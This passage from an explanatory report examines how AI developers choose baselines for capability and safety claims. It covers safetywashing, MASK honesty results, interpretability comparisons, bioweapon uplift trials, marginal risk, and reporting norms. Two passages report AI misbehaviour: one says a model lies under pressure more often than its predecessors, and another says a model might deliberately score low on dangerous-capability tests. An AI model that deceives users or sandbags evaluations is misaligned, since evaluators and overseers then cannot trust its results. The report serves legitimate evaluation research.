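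Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The increase in correct answers alone would have suggested an improvement, but Anthropic also reported the net score, which was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, with the difference within the margin of error.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

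Sometimes a safety score improves only because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. They collected many models' scores on ordinary ability benchmarks and combined them into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which is high when more capable models tend to have better safety scores.

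Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was around 80% for TruthfulQA and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A developer could therefore raise either score by making a more capable model, without doing any work specifically on safety, and present the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. On a test of hazardous knowledge, however, more capable models were less safe, because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

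Another possible baseline is the safety score expected from a model of the same ability. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of capability goes with 0.8 extra points on a truthfulness test, and that a new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on capability and 9 points higher on truthfulness. Its general improvement would account for 8 of those 9 points, leaving 1 that might reflect work on honesty. This estimate depends on the quality of the sample of models used to calculate the 0.8, and a single point is weak evidence.

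A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A doctor who relies on a model is safer if it makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason. Developers may also have improved safety training and general training at the same time, and the correlation would then exaggerate how much of the safety progress came from general training. Ren and colleagues' argument is mainly about where to spend effort. If ordinary development will raise a score, research that raises it slightly faster adds less than research on problems that persist as models improve.

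Some of the same researchers later built a test that separates honesty from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to assert something else, for instance by telling it to promote a company. A statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's answers to the neutral questions, so an honest mistake doesn't count. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest.

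Developers have begun to use MASK. Anthropic includes it in the system card for Mythos 5.1 and reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to state something it can identify as false when it rates the harm as low. But its net score on factual questions was higher than that of every other Claude model except Mythos 5, so a test that measured only accuracy would not have shown the decline in honesty.

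### Simple baselines in safety research

Developers of safety methods also have to choose what to compare them with, and a defence tested only against weak attacks will look stronger than it is. Some of the clearest evidence on baselines comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Much of this work has used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to concepts such as deception, which would let them detect a concept or change its influence on the model.

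Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two Gemma models. One of these methods, difference in means, takes the average internal activity on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't:

v = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent),

where h is the model's internal activity. To detect the concept in a new text, the method measures how far its activity points in the direction v. To steer the model towards the concept, it adds a multiple of v to the activity. For steering, there is an even simpler baseline, which is to ask for the concept in the prompt.

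| Task | Simple baseline | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept (chance is 0.5, perfect is 1) | 0.94 (difference in means) | 0.70 |
| Steering the model (scale from 0 to 2) | 0.89 (prompting) | 0.17 |

Other tests in 2025 reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels, conditions in which they thought sparse autoencoders were most likely to help. The autoencoders beat the standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to those methods brought no consistent improvement. Several other uses, such as finding faults in a dataset, looked promising until the team got similar results with simple alternatives.

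In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better, including on kinds of request it had not seen in training. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research. A monitor that catches harmful requests would have contributed to safety, but the probe already did this better and took less compute.

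The baselines in these comparisons had the advantage of using labelled examples of the concept. Difference in means and linear probes need such examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. *AxBench* chose the autoencoder feature for each concept using automatically generated descriptions of the features. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the detection score rose above 0.9, close to the scores of the simple methods.

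Choosing features more carefully also helps with steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that some features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on what the model writes. Leaving these out made steering two to three times as effective, enough to compete with methods trained on labelled examples. Weak elicitation therefore explains part of the autoencoders' poor result in *AxBench*. If the user can name the concept, though, prompting remains the baseline to beat, and it requires no access to the model's internal activity.

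## Claims that a model adds little risk

When a test measures how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, the model's developer usually hopes for a small difference from the baseline. This reverses the incentive behind inflated capability claims. Choosing a strong baseline or running the new model badly makes the added risk look smaller.

Suppose a new model scores 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge with a plain prompt and 65 with tools and a better prompt, while the best existing model scores 45 and 55 under the same two conditions. With tools and the better prompt, the new model leads by 10 points. A developer who compares the new model's 50 with the existing model's 55 can report that the new model adds no risk. In a launch table, the same developer would rather compare 65 with 45, which shows a 20-point lead.

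### Marginal risk and the meaning of "without"

The usual name for the added danger is marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They defined marginal risk as the additional risk to society compared with older technology, closed models or some other reference point. Their definition is in words, but it amounts to

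marginal risk = R(A + M) − R(A),

where M is the new model, A is everything people could use without it, and R is the risk of harm. The result depends heavily on A. Suppose 8% of attempts at some kind of attack would succeed with the new model and everything else available today.

| What attackers have without the new model | Success rate | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 7 points |
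| Internet search | 4% | 4 points |
| Search and earlier closed models | 6% | 2 points |
| All of these and open-weight models | 7% | 1 point |

A baseline with no tools is unrealistic, since almost everyone can search the internet. Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative. The last row is the right one for deciding whether this release makes an attack more likely today, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole has doubled the success rate from 4% to 8%.

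Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, such as offering the same model only through the developer's own servers. They ask analysts to identify the attackers and the existing risk and defences, estimate the marginal risk, and then consider how defenders could adapt and which assumptions are uncertain. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six studies couldn't show that open models had increased the risk, though their findings may still be correct.

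The method doesn't always show that a model adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce than Photoshop had. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for that. This second finding dates from early 2024 and may no longer hold, given how well Claude Mythos 5.2 now finds vulnerabilities.

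### Human uplift trials

Researchers can estimate both terms of the formula with a human uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with a model and a control group attempts it without one. Such trials were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reports a 2.53-fold uplift for Opus 4, although every plan contained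 critical failures.

Anthropic had concluded beforehand that the risk would be acceptable if uplift was no more than 2.8 times. Opus 4 was below that limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That caution was sensible because the groups were so small. Anthropic reports the Opus 4 and control averages with a margin of plus or minus 13 points each, but doesn't define the margin. If it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 times. If it is a standard error, the interval is much wider.

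A different control group could have changed the conclusion. Opus 4's uplift is 1.5 times when measured against the Sonnet 4 group, but it would be 6.3 times against people with no internet access who scored, say, 10%.

Anthropic also set an upper limit, at which a model would create significant additional risk. This was an uplift of 5 times or a raw gain of 0.8, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. No model could have reached that limit in this trial, because the control group averaged 25% and scores can't exceed 100%, which capped the uplift at 4 times and the raw gain at 0.75.

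A much larger trial tested practical laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups for eight weeks. The control group could use search engines and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

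Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

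The trial was too small to show that there was no uplift, though a developer who cited only the main result could present it that way. Its control group was also fairly strong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so a control group without internet access would probably have done worse, making the measured uplift larger. The uplift might have been smaller if the control group had been free to question experts on the forums.

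The result is also specific to mid-2025 models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants in the AI group as succeeding at one planning step that required no manual skill. According to the notebooks, only 29 started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

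*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for work at a computer. The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. The control group could search the internet with AI features switched off. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 figure is probably an odds ratio, since even the test with the largest improvement showed only about a fourfold increase in score. If a control group gets 20% of answers right, multiplying the odds by 4.16 gives 51%, or about two and a half times as many right answers.

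Zhang and colleagues strengthened the baseline on one task by giving the novices a published paper describing the method. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the uplift, because finding the paper would have been part of the work. They also had scores on four of the tests from experts who used the internet without AI. Novices with AI models beat the experts on three, so AI would still look useful with experts as the control group, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

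*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, compares these two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the trials also measured success differently, since one required people to finish a long sequence of tasks and the other scored answers to separate problems.

Anthropic used more than one comparison group when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols from the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and were significantly better than those from six people with only the internet. Protocols from ten people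 who used the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

The improvement over Opus 4.6 is therefore 2.3 failures. In an earlier trial, people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, which would reduce the improvement to 1.3, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic would consider the result notable only if people with the new model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. Changing the control group can't affect whether a model meets a fixed threshold like this, although somebody still has to justify the number.

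### Under-elicitation

Even with a suitable control group, a trial will underestimate the risk if testers don't bring out the new model's full ability. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting the best from the models. More skilled users would probably show a larger uplift. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI models never uploaded an image for analysis. Using the models more wasn't enough by itself, since heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

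Anthropic takes several steps against under-elicitation. It tested a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. It also had the model write five protocols on its own with additional tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 for people using the model, which suggests that the participants weren't holding it back much. On automated tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from several versions of the model, which is the cautious choice when testing for danger, though it would inflate a claim of ability.

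Unequal resources can still make a model look weaker than it is. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, examines a test that compared the model with human specialists on a biological design problem. The specialists were told to spend at most two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and they ask Anthropic to raise the model's budget or show how its score changes with more computation. They agree with Anthropic's overall conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but object that no third party checked it.

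A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In most safety tests, the worry is that a model will behave better than usual if it recognises the test, but in a test of dangerous ability, a low score also makes the model look safe.

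### How a moving baseline accumulates

Suppose a policy allows the release of any model that raises risk by no more than 5% over the models already available. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. After n releases, the policy permits a risk of 1.05ⁿ times the original level. Ten releases permit

1.05¹⁰ = 1.63,

or 63% more risk than at the start, and fifteen permit more than double. The ten releases don't have to come from one company. Five developers with two releases a year each would get there in a year, and each could truthfully report that its own models had added only about 10%.

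These figures show how much the policy permits risk to grow, but the actual risk might grow more slowly, or fall if defences improve. An uplift trial could hardly enforce a 5% limit, however. If 25% of people succeed with existing models, a 5% increase brings the rate to 26.25%, and a trial would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer who finds no significant increase over the previous model may have missed one much larger than 5%. As with safety tables that publish only changes, readers can't see the total without a fixed point of comparison.

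For both Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. In 2025, when Opus 4 scored about the same as an older Claude model on a test of unusual biological knowledge, Anthropic treated the result as only weak evidence of safety. It warned that relying on comparisons with older models could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold.

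Other parts of Anthropic's assessments are more exposed to gradual change. In a second trial with Mythos Preview, on planning a biological catastrophe, a result could count as notable only if it was distinguishable from those of earlier models. If every model is slightly better than the last, that condition might never be met. Graders found the plans consistent with those from earlier models, but they also found technical gaps in even the best plans, so the conclusion didn't rest on the comparison alone.

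Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons raises a similar difficulty. Its written policy refers to significant help for capable attackers. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already provide this, and explained that it meant a major step-change, such as continuous access to a world-leading expert. In June, it placed Mythos 5 below the same threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than before and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A series of small improvements could eventually provide as much help as a world-leading expert without any single release being a major step.

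In July, Anthropic supported its assessment of Claude Opus 5 partly by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic had judged Fable 5's alignment risk very low and found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. Relying on the earlier assessment saves work and is reasonable if that assessment was right, but any error in it would carry over to Opus 5.

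Claims about the speed of AI research also need a fixed baseline. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon reports finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Research could be hardly any faster than it was with the previous Gemini model but much faster than it was before AI tools existed.

### Open-weight models and rivals' releases

The best argument for using current models as the baseline is that blocking a new model prevents little harm, and mainly inconveniences legitimate users, if attackers can already download an equally capable one. Compared with 2023 tools, even a model far weaker than today's free downloads would look dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations still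 don't systematically compare new models with what is already available.

The argument that a model adds little risk is much stronger when the existing model it is compared with is open-weight. A company can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it, but as Kapoor and colleagues point out, nobody can recall weights after their release. An open model that only matches a closed one can still add a lot of risk, because it gives people the same ability without the closed model's safeguards. A comparison on release day is also incomplete, since users can later remove an open model's protections by training it further. The 2026 framework proposes explicit triggers for repeating the evaluation.

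OpenAI dealt with some of these problems when it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. It first trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks, as an attacker might. This version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk in both areas. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and concluded that it might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. This comparison measures marginal risk, because attackers could already download the existing models. The comparison with o3 is useful mainly because o3 was below a fixed threshold. Without that threshold, the result would show only that the open model was weaker than a closed one.

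Some safety policies apply the same reasoning to rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

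That last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, since the one with stronger safeguards must keep them stronger. It doesn't stop the baseline from falling when a third company releases a comparable system with even weaker safeguards. The least careful developer then sets the level that everyone else has to exceed. The requirement about overall risk is a better protection, but only if OpenAI measures the increase from a fixed point and not from the risk its rivals have already created.

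Marginal risk can also fail when nobody has released anything yet. Suppose two developers each have a model, M₁ and M₂, that would raise the success rate of an attack from 4% to 8%, and having both models is no more useful to an attacker than having one. If each developer assumes that the other will release, each calculates

R(A + M₁ + M₂) − R(A + M₂) = 8% − 8% = 0,

or the same with the models exchanged. Both can conclude that their own model adds no risk, although the two releases together double the success rate. Each calculation is correct if the other developer will release regardless. If either would wait on condition that the other did too, an agreement between them could prevent the whole increase.

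## How well existing reporting norms have worked

Conferences, industry groups and governments have rules or guidance on reporting test results. These mostly cover how to describe an experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it, with little on which baseline to use or how to run it. Researchers have often measured whether authors comply, but have rarely tested whether compliance makes reported gains more accurate.

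### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards mainly so that developers would report a model's results separately for different groups of people, such as by age or skin type in photographs. Their template has sections for intended uses, metrics and test data but none for comparisons with rival or older models, so a developer can fill in every section without naming a baseline. A developer who does add a comparison can pick any baseline, and nobody has to check the card before publication.

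Model cards became popular, which *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) attributes partly to developers being able to host the cards themselves. The paper also notes that forms that evaluators must fill in by hand have historically had little uptake. Both can be true if many developers publish a card but leave much of it empty. No published study appears to have tested whether model cards made announced gains more accurate, and their popularity isn't evidence that they did.

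### Conference checklists

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a checklist for authors in 2019. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification for each answer. According to the instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the organisers reject any paper without a checklist before review, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces all 15 questions from the 2024 version. None is about the choice of baseline or the effort spent on it, and two checklists from language research also omit both topics. The table lists the items that come closest.

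| Checklist | Closest item | What a truthful "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | Training and test details, including how authors chose the settings | Whether the baseline got an equal search |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Error bars or other information on significance | Whether the baseline ran under good conditions |
| Language research, 2020–21 | Number of trials in the search for settings | How many trials each method got |
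| Language research, 2020–21 | Settings of the best-performing models | The settings of the models that lost |
| Language research, 2025 | Whether a result is a single run, a mean or a maximum | Whether both sides used the same one |

An author who tuned the new method with 100 trials and ran the baseline once on its default settings could truthfully answer yes to all of these checklist questions, as long as the paper described what happened. The checklists help a careful reader notice the unequal effort but don't stop anyone from announcing the gain.

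Checklists seem to make papers more complete. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four language-research conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the responses for accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that another team had checked by hand, and found that reporting had increased on eight of ten items. The comparison probably overstates the rise, because the later figures are authors' own answers. After that first improvement, reporting hardly changed from one conference to the next. The number of search trials, which a reader would need to spot unequal tuning, was one of only five items marked "yes" for fewer than half of the submissions.

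In medicine, the CONSORT checklist also made clinical trial reports more complete, according to a review cited in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020). Better reporting makes unfair comparisons easier to find, but it doesn't by itself make comparisons fairer.

### Are the answers true?

Pineau and colleagues could check one answer from the 2019 NeurIPS checklist. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. The test was lenient because only one reviewer had to confirm it, though reviewers may also have overlooked some links. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, but they looked at it in 2,255 of them.

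*ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) checked a wider range of questions by hand. Of 119 "yes" answers from 15 NeurIPS papers, 86.6% matched the paper and about 16 didn't. GPT-4, given the same questions, disagreed with about 12 of the wrong answers, but it also got about 16 questions wrong overall. If every question had only two possible answers, GPT-4 missed four wrong answers and challenged about 12 correct ones, so only half of its objections were right. A current model would probably do better than this 2023 one. Half of GPT-4's errors also came from questions that the text alone couldn't settle, for instance because the answer was in a figure.

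At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors a similar assistant, also built on GPT-4. Authors submitted 234 papers to it, and over 70% of those who answered the later survey found it useful. However, the team showed that an author could make the assistant more lenient by having AI rewrite the justifications. A tool that reads only the paper and the checklist cannot independently check how the authors ran the baseline. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes the same objection to the NeurIPS checklist itself, saying that it "verifies intention, not execution".

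Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing checklist answers because it might make authors more careful. The language-research conference EMNLP published its checklists in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected them for 3,214 papers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* They judged 44.9% of the justifications for a "no" to be poor or in bad faith, mostly because they were very short or empty, and found logical contradictions in 6% of the checklists. Many of the questions concern ethics or data, so the 44.9% isn't a failure rate for experimental reporting. It also doesn't show whether publication helped, because nobody had analysed the earlier, private justifications.

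Reviewers don't seem to reward papers just for answering "yes" to every checklist item. Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, but papers with all "yes" answers had acceptance rates 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below average at all four conferences.

### Running the authors' code

STAI-X 2026, a much smaller conference, went further and had an AI agent run the code behind accepted papers (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026, *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*). For every table and figure with experimental results, authors stated which command would reproduce it, how long this would take and how closely the numbers should match. The agent examined the code and ran what it could, and human reviewers decided which problems to send back to the authors. Authors had to resolve these problems before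 the conference would publish their paper.

The audit checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers. Only 48 checks succeeded, but most of the 85 failures had an acceptable explanation, such as private data or an experiment that would take too long. Reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code, crashes and differences between the code and the paper. They closed all 20 after the authors responded, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

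This is stronger evidence of an effect than any of the checklist surveys, because authors repaired specific faults, but it's still weak evidence about baselines. If authors gave the baseline bad settings, their code will reproduce the same low score and the agent will report a match. The audit would catch cases where the submitted code implements the baseline differently from the version used in the paper, which Dong and colleagues mention as a known problem that sometimes occurs.

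Auditors can also make unfair comparisons. Dong and colleagues describe a 2026 effort to reproduce papers from ICML, another large conference. The effort's organisers claimed that one paper's result was wrong, then withdrew the claim after finding that they had compared running times in different units.

### Evaluation Cards

Conference rules don't apply to a company's launch page. Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, to cover all public test results, including those from leaderboards and company announcements. They used 52 papers to draw up a list of what a report should contain, and tested the design in interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The list includes the heading "Pilot and baselines", but evaluators can leave any field on a card empty. Software fills in the cards from existing databases and warns readers when a result lacks the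 settings needed to repeat it or when two sources disagree.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. On tests of agents, the evaluation's plan and limits were always missing. Developers' own reports were the least complete. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none.

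The zero probably exaggerates how little developers disclose, because it covers only the records in a database, not everything a company has published. For example, Google states in its notes for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that it ran the model through its public interface with default sampling settings and high thinking. A reader can find this in a separate file, but a record copied from a leaderboard may not include it. The finding still fairly describes what most readers see beside a score.

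For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so a reader who suspects that a developer has understated a rival's score will rarely find a second measurement to compare it with. It is less clear how often second measurements disagree with the first. Reuel and colleagues report a difference of more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with several sources, but in 51.9% of a narrower set of 181 groups of results from different organisations. Some of these differences may be noise, because the 5% threshold does not account for chance.

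The cards carry no penalty, grade or minimum standard. Policy staff who saw them in the interviews said the cards saved time, which suggests they are useful to readers. It is unknown whether the cards will lead developers to report more or choose fairer baselines.

### Fixed test rules in computing

Computer makers had the same problem long before AI developers did, and they agreed on much stricter rules. SPEC, an industry consortium founded in 1988, publishes sets of real programs for measuring processor speed. In SPEC CPU 2017, a computer's speed score compares its running time on each program with that of a fixed reference machine, an old Sun server. If machine A takes time Aᵢ on program i and the reference machine takes Rᵢ, then over n programs

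score of A = [(R₁/A₁) × (R₂/A₂) × … × (Rₙ/Aₙ)]^(1/n).

Dividing A's score by B's cancels the reference times, so the result depends only on A and B. A company therefore can't make its lead over a rival look larger by choosing a slower reference machine, though it can still choose which rival to mention.

SPEC also separates base results, which are compulsory, from peak results, which are optional. For a base result, the tester must use the same compiler options for all programs written in the same language, while for a peak result the tester can choose the best options for each program. Suppose a new machine scores 100 base and 110 peak, and an old one scores 90 and 99. Comparing base with base or peak with peak gives a gain of 11%, but comparing the new machine's peak with the old one's base gives 22%. Publishing both kinds of result lets a reader catch this mismatch. SPEC's fair-use rules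 also require anyone who advertises a comparison to state its basis.

SPEC's members review results before the consortium publishes them, but gaming has continued. One program in the first set, from 1989, spent nearly all its time multiplying matrices. Compiler writers found a way to speed up that calculation, which raised scores on the program several-fold, and SPEC dropped it from the next set. In 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant because versions of Intel's compiler contained an optimisation aimed at one test program. The rules let SPEC identify and label the affected results, but buyers could have relied on some of them for over a year before that.

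MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, applies similar rules to the hardware and software that train and run AI models. In its closed division, every entrant has to use an equivalent of the same reference model, much like testing in a common harness, and the training score is the time needed to reach a set level of quality. Entrants in the open division can change the model, which is like letting each developer use its best harness.

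MLPerf's training rules also address unequal tuning. When entrants review one another's submissions before publication, they can adopt a rival's settings and run their own system again, so a company with a small tuning budget can benefit from a larger company's search. To reduce the effect of luck, entrants must run each training benchmark several times, and the score excludes the fastest and slowest runs. Anyone who publicly compares two results must disclose differences such as the division, the version of the test or the number of chips.

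Companies can still choose which MLPerf tests to enter, and many enter only a few, so a missing result may mean the company did badly on that test. They can also put far more engineering into the tests than a customer could put into an ordinary task. No controlled study seems to have compared the gains companies advertise under SPEC's or MLPerf's rules with the gains they advertise without those rules. The best evidence that the rules matter is that reviewers reject some results, whereas nobody has the authority to reject the results table published with a new AI model.

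This approach only partly transfers to AI models. MLPerf's closed division can hold the model constant because the entrants are selling chips and software. An AI developer is selling the model, and the prompts and tools that suit it may be part of the improvement. A rule that fixed the prompts and tools would therefore hide some real gains. Publishing both a base and a peak score for each model would avoid this problem.

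### Leaderboards and independent evaluators

A maintained leaderboard makes the best reported score easy to look up, which may be why Ritzert found fewer out-of-date baselines on graph datasets that have one. When entrants rather than the organiser run the tests, the leaderboard may mix harnesses, budgets and numbers of attempts. Independent evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Vals AI usually test many models with the same procedure. This gives readers the older model's score under the new model's conditions, which is the figure most often missing from launch tables. For example, Vals AI's rerun of Terminal-Bench 2.1 confirmed Gemini 3.8 Flash's gain over its predecessor but not its lead over rivals.

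An outside score can be less accurate than the developer's, as Vals AI's implausibly low result for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own harness showed. Evaluators also can't make a developer use their numbers. If a company announces a 12-point gain and an evaluator later finds a 4-point gain, the evaluator's finding will probably reach fewer people.

Cost limits how much evaluators can check. Nearly anyone could afford to repeat Vals AI's run of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the larger test of o3 on ARC-AGI cost about $456,000 for 100 tasks at later prices. Few independent groups could pay that to test one model, let alone the baseline as well. If the developer pays, the evaluator depends on the company whose claims it is checking.

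The other limit is access to models. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors can typically use only a model's public interface. This lets them measure what customers get, but not test a version without safeguards or one that the developer has withdrawn. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it under new conditions, so its published score becomes the only baseline available.

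*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that outside evaluators also report who they are, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed their work. This would help readers judge why two evaluators disagree. Like most formats of this kind, it's a proposal, and no study appears to have tested its effect.

### The double-blind pilot

Testing through a public interface also gives the developer the questions, and it could then train its next model on them, even by accident. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the model's weights, which companies guard closely. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both problems, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026.

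The method uses a secure enclave, a computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Double Blind Evals*. The enclave first produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which both parties check. The developer then sends in its confidential weights, the evaluator sends in its confidential questions, and each approves the other's code. Either party can hide parts of its code, but only if software confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave then runs the test, releases the results to whoever the parties have agreed on, and shuts down.

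The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, used safety prompts from MLCommons that no model had processed, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. A 2024 trial of the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used a public model and public questions.

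Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot tested whether two organisations could keep their secrets from each other. In a clinical trial, "double-blind" means that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the treatment, which protects the comparison with the control group. The pilot had no control group or comparison model, and Trask and colleagues report no scores. It has no bearing on which baseline a developer chooses or how the developer runs it.

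Trask and colleagues disclose that even the secrecy had gaps. Google's model relied on proprietary code that the evaluators couldn't fully inspect, because rewriting it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted this. The guarantee also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against the user. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. A test on another company's servers would have been stronger evidence.

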